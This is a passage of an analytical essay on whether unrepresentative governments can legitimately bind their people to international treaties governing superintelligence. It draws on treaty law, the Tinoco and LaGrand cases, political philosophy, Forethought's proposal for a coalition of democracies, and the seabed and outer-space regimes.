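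If Myanmar were to join an AI treaty, the other parties would have to decide whose signature to accept. The National Unity Government's ambassador to the UN has a better claim to popular consent, but the generals hold the capital and the largest cities, where any big data centre would probably be. An inspection agency would be tempted to deal with the generals. Other institutions have already departed from the UN General Assembly's choice. In February 2022 the International Court of Justice heard a minister from the military government while the National Unity Government's ambassador sat in the Assembly. Amirfar and colleagues, whose law firm has advised a member of the National Unity Government, say this was the first time two governments had represented one state in those two bodies during the same session. The court's choice mattered to the Rohingya because the National Unity Government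 had tried to withdraw Myanmar's objections to Gambia's case, while the military maintained them.

The great powers can also leave a country with nobody to speak for it. In September 2021 the United States and China agreed to keep both claimants to Myanmar's seat from addressing the Assembly, according to the American think tank CFR. In 1974 the Assembly rejected the delegates of South Africa's apartheid government, which most South Africans could not vote for, but it did not give black South Africans a vote in the Assembly instead. In 2022 the Assembly postponed its decision on the Taliban a second time, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022), which left Afghanistan's seat with an envoy of a republic that had collapsed the year before.

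### How many people live under unrepresentative governments?

An *unrepresentative government* is one that its people cannot freely choose, criticise or remove. By one widely used measure, most people live under such governments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts 74 percent of the world's population, or 6 billion people, in autocracies at the end of 2025. Its data come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which uses ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. The report counts a country as an electoral democracy only if it has free and fair elections, votes for all adults, parties that can compete on reasonably level terms, and elected officials who actually hold power.

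The 74 percent depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of these standards. If India's 1.4 billion people were counted as living in a democracy, the share would drop to about 56 percent. Our World in Data, which uses V-Dem's ratings, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for most of the fall. Yet Indian voters deprived the ruling party of its parliamentary majority in 2024, which voters in China have no way to do. Counting only closed autocracies, which don't hold multiparty elections for their top offices, gives 2.3 billion people, or 28 percent of humanity. The share of people whose government isn't accountable to them probably lies between 28 and 74 percent, and a single exact figure would be misleading.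 V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so past figures change.

Freedom House, an American organisation, produces a separate index of political rights and civil liberties. It rates about 45 percent of countries "Free" (Richter, 2026, *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*), while V-Dem counts 87 democracies among 179 countries, or 49 percent. The categories don't match exactly because Freedom House has a middle group, "Partly Free", to which it moved India in 2021. Both indexes show a decline, however. Freedom House found that 54 countries became less free in 2025 and 35 became freer, while Nord and colleagues count 44 countries moving toward autocracy and 18 toward democracy.

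These figures count countries, and so would the conference in the book's draft treaty. Autocracies would have a slim majority there if all 179 countries joined. A council of two would consist of China, a closed autocracy, and the United States, a democracy that V-Dem no longer classes as liberal because checks on the president have weakened. Whether or not an autocrat's signature can bind his people, autocrats' delegates would be negotiating for billions of people who cannot punish them for a bad deal.

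### States outside the treaty, and people not yet born

A council of the United States and China would exclude every other government, however democratic. Kenya, for example, has an elected government that could easily send a delegate. Procedurally, this kind of exclusion would be the easiest to end, but each new member would dilute the founders' power. By contrast, a government that chooses to stay out of a treaty is still making a decision on its citizens' behalf. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Indian and Israeli voters could at least debate that decision.

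*Future people* do not exist yet but will live with the results of a decision. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, roughly 2.5 billion people will be born by 2045, MacAskill's deadline for replacing his first treaty. Philosophers disagree about what anyone owes to people whose existence depends on the choice being made. Negotiators also cannot ask future people what they want, as they could ask people in a refugee camp.

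### People whom democracies leave out

Children are 29 percent of the world's population, and almost none of them can vote. Their parents may vote with them in mind, and most children will eventually get a vote themselves. This is usually adequate, because a new generation can repeal old laws. But a child born this year won't turn eighteen until 2044, which would be too late if governments fix the target of a superintelligence in the 2030s and nobody can change it afterwards.

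Resident non-citizens usually cannot vote on the laws they live under. In Luxembourg they make up nearly half the population. In a 2015 referendum there, 78 percent of voters opposed letting long-term foreign residents vote in national elections, and the foreign residents could not vote in the referendum. A Portuguese citizen in Luxembourg would have Portugal's government representing her in treaty negotiations, but Luxembourg would decide how the treaty applied to her daily life. Some authors would also count animals and digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) among those left out.

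Many people belong to several of these groups, so adding up the totals would count them more than once. UNHCR reports that about 1.6 million stateless people are also displaced, and that children make up 46 percent of the stateless people whose age it knows. A ten-year-old Rohingya girl in a Bangladeshi camp is stateless, a refugee and too young to vote. Even if Bangladesh made her a citizen tomorrow, she could not vote for another eight years, and Bangladesh would have no vote under a council of two.

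## Can an unrepresentative government commit its people?

Under international law, an unrepresentative government that effectively controls a state can bind it by treaty, and the obligation remains after that government falls. This rule doesn't settle whether the government has any moral right to commit the people it rules.

### The dictator's signature

Lawyers usually start with a case that followed a coup in Costa Rica. In January 1917 the secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, overthrew President Alfredo González. He then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and ruled until August 1919. The restored government annulled his contracts, including an oil concession and a debt to the Royal Bank of Canada, and Britain brought claims on behalf of the two companies affected. Both governments agreed to let William Howard Taft, the American chief justice and a former president, decide the claims.

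Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had taken power in breach of its constitution and that Britain had never recognised him. Taft rejected both arguments in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). He asked only whether Tinoco had actually governed, and found that the courts sat, Congress legislated and no rival government operated in the country. The United States and its allies had refused recognition largely because of how Tinoco came to power, so their refusal proved little about whether he was in control. Taft also quoted a legal scholar's view that the treaties of such a government are in general "valid obligations of the state".

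Britain still lost both claims. The case digest in Probe International's *Great Britain v. Costa Rica* (1988) describes the bank's dealings as "full of irregularities". The bank knew the money was for Tinoco himself, who was about to leave the country. The oil concession lacked an approval that Tinoco's own constitution required. A ruler could bind Costa Rica when he acted as its government, but not when the other side knew he was acting for personal gain. By analogy, a clause that made a superintelligence loyal to a named dictator might not bind his country. But Taft was judging private contracts, and nobody has tested the analogy on a treaty.

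The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties. Its preamble describes them as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a state without presenting further proof of authority, and the other negotiators do not have to ask how that person took office.

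The Convention also contains a closed list of grounds on which a state can challenge a treaty's validity, and dictatorship is not among them. The grounds include error, fraud, bribery of a delegate by another negotiating state, threats against a delegate, and the unlawful threat or use of force against the state. A state can also object if its delegate manifestly broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties, but this is unlikely to apply to a dictator who wrote his own constitution.

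The coercion rules protect states and their delegates from foreigners, so a ruler who uses force to silence his own people doesn't break them. A country that signed an AI treaty because another had unlawfully threatened to bomb its data centres could treat the treaty as void. A threat to cut off its chips probably wouldn't count, because the governments that negotiated the Vienna Convention left economic pressure out of the rule on force and condemned it in a separate declaration.

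A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission listed eight examples, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. Governments could not validly agree to build an AI that enslaved a minority, but an AI that ignored the minority's interests would probably break none of these bans. The list also includes the right of peoples to self-determination, and a lawyer could argue that permanently shutting a people out of all control over superintelligence violates that right. The argument would be new, and under the Convention only a party to the treaty could bring it, so the minority would need a government willing to sue.

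A democracy that replaces a dictatorship inherits its treaties. In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and in 1992 its elected government declared the treaty terminated, partly because the political situation had changed so much. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a change of circumstances can end a treaty only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the court found that the political conditions of 1977 were not.

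A new democracy could leave a ban on AI training if the treaty contained a withdrawal clause, as Finke recommends. But withdrawing would not stop a superintelligence that was already pursuing a target the country's former dictator had helped to choose.

### Why control is enough

Treaties would be of little use if every revolution cancelled them. China's rivals would be unlikely to dismantle their own data centres in return for a promise that would lapse if the Communist Party lost power. The rule that treaties survive a change of government can also work against dictators. Burma had an elected government when it ratified the Genocide Convention in 1956, and Gambia could rely on that ratification more than sixty years later because the military coups in between had not cancelled it.

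The other reason for the rule is that there is no impartial judge of regimes, so governments would have to judge one another, and they have interests of their own. As Taft noted, the United States refused to recognise Tinoco but also discouraged González's supporters from taking up arms, since unrest in Central America might have hurt the Allies in the First World War. In 1907 the Central American republics had agreed not to recognise any government that took power in a coup until free elections had restored constitutional order, but all except Nicaragua accepted Tinoco after his one-sided election.

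Even so, control is a poor measure of popular support. Taft wrote of the people's "acquiescence", but he did not think it mattered why Tinoco had been able to govern peacefully, so obedience out of fear would count too. In 1919 Tinoco's opponents could at least organise against him from abroad, and he left. A ruler whose police and soldiers were machines might never have to fear such opposition. His control would be beyond dispute, so by Taft's test nobody would have a stronger claim to represent the country.

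### Consent from someone with no right to give it

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to make rules. They reject the view that the consent of states is enough, because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, and a government with no right to rule its people cannot pass such a right on to an international body. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had already argued in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System* (2004) that majority voting among states does not solve this problem. The conference in the book's draft treaty would be open to the same objection.

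Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democracies, but they don't think it is enough on its own. A poor democracy can't really refuse to join the World Trade Organization, because staying out would cost it too much. International officials' decisions are many steps removed from the voters who supposedly authorised them. Elected governments answer to their own voters, so an institution run by rich democracies may serve the world's poorest people badly.

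Their own standard starts from the presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It should also avoid serious human rights violations, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would match, and follow its own stated procedures and goals. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to check this, and to contest whom the institution answers to. An institution might fall short of one or two of these requirements and still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough.

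A ban on dangerous AI training could do reasonably well by this standard even if an autocracy helped write it, provided that it worked, outsiders could see the evidence, and the parties could revise it. A permanent alignment target would do badly however many governments signed, because no one could contest it afterwards. The standard may even be too lenient for such a target, since Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that perform only a few of the functions of a government, and a superintelligence might perform most of them.

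*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because they do useful things, even if they are undemocratic and came out of unfair bargaining. Lefkowitz denies that people are entitled to a global democracy just because decisions made elsewhere affect them. His reason is that countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens need a common legal order that substantially erodes sovereignty in order to treat each other justly. That might no longer be true if one project came to control a superintelligence.

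### What recognition is worth to a dictator

In a 2006 talk, *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge named four privileges that other states give whoever holds power in a country: borrowing in its name, signing treaties for it, buying arms and selling its natural resources. Pogge has compared the last to thieves overpowering the guards of a warehouse and selling what is inside. The thieves' buyer does not become the owner, but if a group overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, courts all over the world will treat the buyer as the owner.

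Pogge's complaint is partly about incentives. If seizing power brings loans and oil money, more people will try to seize it, and those who succeed can pay soldiers to keep them there. Political scientists disagree about how strongly oil has these effects. But a treaty that gave each government votes over superintelligence, or a share of the profits, would give people more reason to seize power. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, a general who overthrew an elected president could immediately take over the country's free shares.

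Pogge's objection is a strong argument against giving autocrats votes and profits, but it applies only weakly to duties, such as those they accept by signing a ban. A dictator gains no money or soldiers by letting inspectors into his data centres, and other countries would be in more danger if his promise to admit them did not count.

### Must the government be a democracy?

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that liberal societies should accept some undemocratic peoples as full partners, including in treaties, and should not press them to become liberal. He held that institutions can be unjust and still legitimate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains, legitimacy "makes weaker demands than justice". In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described such a people, which he called "decent". It has no competitive elections, but its government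 does not attack its neighbours, respects basic human rights and pursues a conception of the common good. The government also consults the groups that make up society, allows dissent and gives objectors a serious answer.

Rawls used the term "benevolent absolutism" for societies whose rulers respect human rights but give their people no meaningful part in decisions, and he did not count these societies as well ordered. His example of a decent people, Kazanistan, was imaginary, and it is hard to find a real one. His standard still suggests asking a government that signs an AI treaty whom it consulted, whether they could object safely, and whether anyone answered them. A government that jails people for criticising its AI policy would fail this standard.

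Critics such as Pogge reply that Rawls should ask what each person would accept rather than what representatives of whole peoples would. If her group's spokesmen ignore her, a woman in Kazanistan has no more say than she would under an ordinary autocrat.

The lawyer Thomas Franck was more hopeful, arguing in *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (1992) that international law was starting to require democracy. Governments had accepted duties on self-determination, free expression and elections, and were inviting foreign observers to monitor the voting. When soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, the other states of the Americas refused to accept the new rulers, and in 1994 the Security Council authorised force to restore him.

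Later practice is mixed. The UN let an opponent of Myanmar's generals keep the country's seat, but it did not announce a rule that coup leaders may not speak for a country. Autocratic governments also still sign treaties every year. Even if Franck's right exists, a dictator's violation of it does not invalidate the treaties he signs. The violation would invalidate them only if states accepted democratic government as a peremptory norm, and many states have undemocratic governments with reason to refuse.

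### The case for state consent

Even if a dictator has no right to speak for his people, a defender of state consent can ask who would speak for them instead. In the past, foreigners have often done so. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African government took part. Some of the African rulers they ignored were despots, but their subjects did not become freer when Europeans stopped asking for the rulers' consent.

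Requiring every state's consent, however bad its government, gives weak countries some protection against strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reject this as a reason to require it, because tyrannies could then veto valuable institutions. They add that weak states are a majority in international bodies and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies.

That reply works better for the World Trade Organization than for superintelligence. Weak states could not form a majority on a council of two, or in a project where the United States held 52 percent of the votes. And if the institution itself controlled the most powerful technology in the world, strong states could be as dangerous acting inside it as outside it. Uganda's consent would then matter a lot to Ugandans, even though their government does not represent them well.

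Autocrats also share some interests with their people. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and the treaty's protection of the ozone layer has prevented skin cancers among Chinese citizens as it has elsewhere. A dictator presumably does not want superintelligence to kill him and everyone around him, so his people can expect him to bargain fairly hard to prevent that. But their interests differ on the alignment target, since he would like an AI that helps governments keep order, which the people he has imprisoned would not want.

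### A coalition of democracies

Some writers would rather leave autocrats out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The project's leaders would choose what the AI obeys. If the AI improves itself quickly enough, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a rival. How likely this is depends on how fast, long-lasting and concentrated the progress is. The note is a work in progress, and its recommendations are "weakly held".

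On that assumption, Forethought wants governments to run the project, with several of them involved. A footnote explains why with a deliberately simple model. If each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent if *n* is four.

The model assumes that the leaders' motives are independent, but they may not be, since dozens of countries are moving toward autocracy at once. If there were a 5 percent chance of a political trend that corrupted all the leaders together, the risk could never fall below 5 percent, however many countries joined. The risk also depends on the voting rule. In MacAskill's design, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so for those *n* is one and the risk is the full 20 percent.

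Forethought proposes a temporary arrangement that would fix each country's voting weight in advance, so that no country could gain power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside it would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but authoritarian ones would get little formal power.

The note names eight likely members: the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. It favours such a coalition over global democracy partly on the grounds that Washington probably would not accept anything wider. It adds that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither arrangement would represent. That is true, but it does not explain why Indian voters are excluded. India, Brazil and Kenya all hold contested elections, and the eight were chosen mainly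 for their chips, AI companies and alliances.

### Eight orders of magnitude

Forethought also argues that global democracy would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from the hundreds of millions in the coalition to all eight billion people adds only one more. The eight countries have roughly 750 million people, so the arithmetic is about right. Some other changes look strange on this scale, though.

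| Change | Gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One dictator becomes a junta of ten | 1.0 |
| The eight countries' 750 million people become all 8.2 billion | 1.0 |
| A country where only men vote gives women the vote | 0.3 |

Legitimacy can't be measured in orders of magnitude. If it could, adding nine generals to a one-man dictatorship would increase legitimacy as much as giving more than seven billion people a voice, and over three times as much as giving women the vote. Denying women the vote is wrong because they live under the laws and have the same claim as men to help make them, even when millions of men already vote.

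Forethought intends the scale to measure moral diversity and does not claim that it measures legitimacy. Its theory is that a wide range of views makes it more likely that some decision-makers will be thoughtful and that the rest will have to compromise. Diversity probably does show diminishing returns. If one person in a thousand holds some view, a random sample of 10,000 people has only about a 0.005 percent chance of missing it, so four orders of magnitude would be plenty.

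But the coalition is not a random sample of humanity. Hindus are about 15 percent of the world's people and less than 1 percent of the population of the coalition's eight countries. 10,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world might represent humanity's moral diversity better than 750 million people from eight rich countries.

### Do most people want a strongman?

Forethought's most controversial argument is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. Forethought says that in a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the likely coalition countries.

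The figures come from interviews that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in 2023. Its report *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives 31 percent as the median for all 24 countries, with results ranging from 85 percent in India to 8 percent in Sweden. The report does not contain the number 64.

The country figures in *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) suggest that Forethought's 64 percent is an average weighted by population. A simple average of the 24 countries could not be much above 50 percent, even if nobody who liked strong leaders also liked military rule. Weighting by population gives between 58 and 70 percent for all 24 countries and between 26 and 40 percent for the eight coalition countries, so both of Forethought's numbers are plausible as weighted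 averages. But India supplies over two-fifths of the weight in the larger group, and without it that group's average falls to between 39 and 60 percent.

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports majorities for representative democracy in every country surveyed. Respondents could approve of as many systems as they liked, so we can't conclude that most of these people want a dictator. When interviewers asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. The share who did reached 1 percent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

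The survey is also a poor guide to whom a coalition should admit. It covered only countries with at least some elements of representative democracy, so it doesn't show what people in China or Saudi Arabia would choose. People's opinions also don't closely match their countries' institutions. Wike and colleagues found that 31 percent of Britons liked the idea of a strong leader unchecked by parliament or the courts, compared with 15 percent of Hungarians, although V-Dem at the time classified Hungary as an autocracy and Britain as a democracy. By this measure, Sweden has a better claim to membership than Japan or South Korea, where a third or more liked the idea.

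Pew also asked people about governing their own country. An Indian who wants a strong leader in Delhi presumably does not want a strong leader in Washington to have a superintelligence. A world assembly whose members each wanted a strong leader from their own country would find it hard to agree on one.

### Letting the autocrat in, or keeping him out

Excluding an autocrat from a treaty leaves his people with no say in it, but including him gives a say to the person who silences them. How bad each choice is depends on what he would vote on. Scher and colleagues think a ban on training needs China's participation, and China's people would be safer if it took part. China's government could misuse its say over inspections and computing limits, but it would not gain a say over what a superintelligence values.

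For a decision about the alignment target, it matters whether an autocrat can help pass a proposal or only block one. In Forethought's model, the risk that the project is captured is 0.16 percent if four democratic leaders would all have to conspire to capture it. Replacing one of them with an autocrat who is certain to conspire raises the risk to 0.8 percent, because only three democrats then have to conspire. Adding him as a fifth member whose agreement is also required leaves the risk at 0.16 percent. A veto for the autocrat would therefore not make capture easier, and it would give his country some defence against foreigners, but he could also use it to block a clause protecting dissidents.

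A treaty could also bind an autocracy without giving it a vote. The Organization of American States can suspend a member after a coup, as it did with Honduras in 2009, and its 2001 democratic charter requires the suspended state to keep meeting its obligations. The African Union also suspends governments after coups, but a ruler can easily get round such a rule. It suspended Egypt in 2013 and readmitted it the next year, after the general who had led the coup won an election with about 97 percent of the vote. The rule also applies only after a coup, so it does not cover Eritrea, which has never held a national election to choose its government.

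A government as powerful as China's would be unlikely to accept treaty duties without a vote, though a weaker autocracy might if the benefits were large enough. Its people would be no better represented than before. Their ruler would have no vote on the alignment target, but they would depend on foreign governments, which they could not vote out either.

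## Can a treaty create duties to people outside its parties?

Governments can promise in a treaty to protect or benefit people whom none of them represents, and they have made such promises about the seabed, outer space and conquered colonies. These promises bind the governments that made them, but the people they concern can seldom enforce them, because those governments usually decide who may complain about a breach and what happens next.

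### States that stay out

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. A duty binds that state only if it accepts the duty in writing, but the parties may presume that it agrees to a right unless it indicates otherwise.

If the United States and China alone banned large training runs, Kenya could lawfully continue its own. But the rule protects Kenya only from legal duties. A superintelligence that the two powers built together could transform Kenyans' lives without imposing any legal duty on Kenya, so the Convention's rules on outsiders would give Kenya no ground for complaint.

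Rights for outsiders are also insecure. An outsider must meet any conditions attached to the right, and the parties can later revoke it unless they evidently meant it to be irrevocable without the outsider's consent. MacAskill's plan would give some countries free shares. If any of those countries were not parties to the treaty, the founders could probably cancel their shares by amending it. Adding a sentence that makes the shares irrevocable without the holder's consent would protect Kenya much better.

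A treaty rule can also become binding, as custom, on states that haven't joined the treaty if states generally follow it and regard it as law. That normally takes years, and a state that objects consistently from the start can usually stay exempt.

All these rules concern states, so a stateless Rohingya woman gains nothing from them. Her position depends on whether a treaty can give rights directly to a person.

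### Railway officials and two brothers in Arizona

Danzig, now the Polish city of Gdańsk, became a free city under League of Nations protection after the First World War, and Poland took over its railways. A 1921 agreement between the two governments set the terms for Danzig officials who moved into Polish service. When Danzig argued that these officials could sue the Polish railways for money due under the agreement, Poland replied that a treaty creates rights only between governments.

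In its advisory opinion *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice agreed that a treaty cannot "as such" create rights for individuals. But it said that governments may intend to adopt "definite rules creating individual rights" that national courts can enforce. The court looked for that intention in the wording of the agreement at issue and in how the two sides had applied it. It found the intention there, partly because several articles dealt with matters that naturally lead to claims for money.

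A judge can apply a clause on pensions by working out what a retired signalman should have received. A clause saying that AI shall benefit humanity contains no amount, date or recipient, so a court would have trouble finding the same intention in it. The railway officials also had a government to represent them, since Danzig was a party to the agreement and argued their case.

The International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001) concerned two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom an Arizona court sentenced to death in 1984 for a murder during an attempted bank robbery. Under a 1963 treaty on consulates, the police should have told them they could contact German officials. Nobody did, and by the time the brothers learned of this right elsewhere, American procedural rules barred them from using the violation to challenge their sentences.

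Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on 24 February 1999. Germany applied to the International Court of Justice on the evening of 2 March, about 27 hours before his brother Walter's execution. The next day the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter alive until the case was decided, but Arizona executed him that day. In 2001 the court ruled by fourteen votes to one that the United States had breached its obligations to the brothers as well as to Germany. It also ruled that its interim orders are binding, which the United States had disputed.

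So the treaty had given rights to two individuals, but only their country of nationality could bring a claim over those rights to the court. A stateless prisoner would have had no consulate to contact and no government to sue on his behalf. The route became narrower in 2005, when the United States, after losing a similar case to Mexico, withdrew from the protocol that had let other countries bring these disputes.

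Some human rights treaties go further by letting people bring complaints themselves. The 46 parties to the European Convention on Human Rights must secure its rights for everyone within their jurisdiction, whatever their nationality, and anyone whose rights a party has violated can apply to a court in Strasbourg. In 1992 Slovenia, newly independent, removed about 26,000 people from its register of permanent residents. Twenty years later the court ruled in favor of a group of them, some of whom were stateless, and Slovenia had to pay them compensation.

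The word "jurisdiction" excludes many people, however. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a television station in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Relatives sued the NATO members that were parties to the Convention, but the court refused to hear the case because the victims had not been within those countries' jurisdiction. The court has since extended the Convention to people abroad when a party's soldiers detain them or control the territory they are in. A woman in Malawi harmed by an AI in a Frankfurt data centre would still struggle to show that she was within Germany's jurisdiction.

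Outside Europe the remedies are often weaker. A UN committee hears individual complaints under the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, but its findings are not formally binding. It can hear complaints only against states that have accepted the procedure, which the United States and China have not done.

### A seabed that belongs to mankind

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly that rich countries would soon divide up the deep ocean floor, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted his idea for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, which makes up about half of the ocean floor. Under the Convention, rights to the Area's minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole". The parties also agreed never to amend the common heritage principle.

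The Convention set up the International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf, including by signing mining contracts. States run the Authority. Each of the roughly 170 parties has a vote in its Assembly, and a Council of 36 states makes many of the important decisions. Industrial countries disliked the original terms, and a 1994 agreement gave them more protection. Four large consumers of metals now form a voting group on the Council, and any three of them can block most decisions of substance. Rejecting a mining plan that the Authority's technical commission has recommended requires two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every voting group. The agreement also reserves a Council seat for the United States, which has never joined the Convention.

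The Authority has a duty to share the financial benefits of mining fairly, with particular regard for developing countries and for peoples who have not achieved independence. Treaties of this kind rarely include the second group, who have no government to negotiate for them. But governments have never agreed on how the money would reach them.

More than thirty years after it opened, the Authority has no mining royalties to distribute, because nobody has mined the Area commercially. Governments are still negotiating a formula for the royalties. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has also shared scientific data, and contractors have paid to train several hundred people from developing countries.

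The choice of formula would matter a great deal. Suppose mining brought in $100 million a year to distribute. An equal split among all people would give each person about 1.2 cents. An equal split among 170 governments would give each about $590,000, or $59 per Tuvaluan and 0.04 cents per Indian. A stateless person would get 1.2 cents under the first formula but nothing under the second, unless some government chose to include her.

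The Authority also sets aside some areas for developing countries. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two companies that hold such areas, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, fully owns both.

### A miner goes to court

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up deep-sea mining, including in international waters, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. The Metals Company then applied, through an American subsidiary, to mine under a 1980 United States law. The areas it wants overlap substantially with those its Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries already hold under contracts with the Authority, according to Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*. Because the United States has not joined the Convention, the Authority can put pressure only on its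 own member states and contractors. It opened an inquiry into whether the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries had broken their contracts.

On 5 June 2026 the Nauruan subsidiary sued the Authority. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported that the subsidiary wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, which was up for renewal in July. The Tongan subsidiary brought a parallel case. These were the first contentious cases to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court that the Convention created for disputes over the Area.

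The Chamber sided partly with the companies on 18 July. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the unanimous Nauruan order requires the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions well enough for the company to answer them. The judges did not suspend the inquiry, noting that the Convention bars them from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion. Within days the Council extended the Nauruan contract for five years. At the same meeting, it again postponed the rules for commercial mining, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

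The subsidiary could sue because it had a contract. *Standing* is the right to bring a complaint before a court or similar body. In disputes over the Area, the Convention gives standing to member states, the Authority, and companies that hold or seek contracts. A fisher in Kiribati who feared for her catch would have no standing, although as a member of mankind she is supposedly one of the seabed's owners. When the Chamber prepared its first advisory opinion in 2010, it also declined to let Greenpeace and the conservation group WWF take part as advisers to the court.

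A contractor can reasonably expect a fair hearing. Antsygina rejects a Greenpeace campaigner's suggestion that the cases are only a "distraction tactic", though she accepts that they may also help the company justify its American plans. The Authority can still suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. The Chamber may later decide whether the companies are using their separate legal identities to evade the treaty.

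Opponents of the American licence have had to find another basis for a lawsuit. Two conservation groups sued the US ocean agency NOAA on 30 September, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the two groups. They argue that NOAA unlawfully withheld documents from the public when it certified the company's exploration application. Their case rests on the transparency rules in the 1980 American law and does not depend on the declaration that the seabed is the heritage of mankind.

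On 9 November, The Metals Company was still waiting for its licence and permit, and said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). If NOAA approves, a company will for the first time have one government's permission to take minerals that some 170 other governments have agreed belong to everyone. The common heritage principle may have helped hold miners back until now, but so did the cost of working four kilometres under water, and the two effects are hard to separate.

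Lawyers disagree about how much of the Convention binds the United States. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, separates the bargain over who gets the minerals from the duties to prevent pollution. He argues that the main pollution duties, including the duty to assess environmental damage beforehand, bind the United States as customary international law, partly because of its own past practice. Sediment from mining spreads beyond the licensed area and harms others, whatever the licence permits. If Mathlouthi is right, people outside an AI treaty would probably find it easier to hold a government to a duty not to harm them than to a duty to share its profits with them.

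Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes putting practical pressure on outsiders instead. Countries already close their ports and markets to boats that fish outside international rules, and he suggests similar measures against unregulated mining. Parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to a state that stayed out, or to buy its AI services, but this would not work well against the country that designs most of the chips.

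### Outer space

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and these activities are the "province of all mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over the Moon. But the treaty created no authority, court or formula for sharing the benefits, and governments have interpreted it in their own interests. Since 2015 American law has let citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids or the Moon, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. A 1979 agreement that would have treated the Moon's resources more like the seabed's has fewer than twenty parties, none of them a leading space power.

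The treaty has probably helped keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, because it explicitly bans them there. But a country that gained nothing from space would find it very hard to show that anyone had broken the promise to benefit it.

### Governing other people as a trust

After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire among themselves as *mandates*. In the Covenant of the League of Nations, they called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". Britain, France, South Africa and other governing states had to send yearly reports to the Permanent Mandates Commission, most of whose members came from countries without mandates. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, and the commission did not hear them in person.

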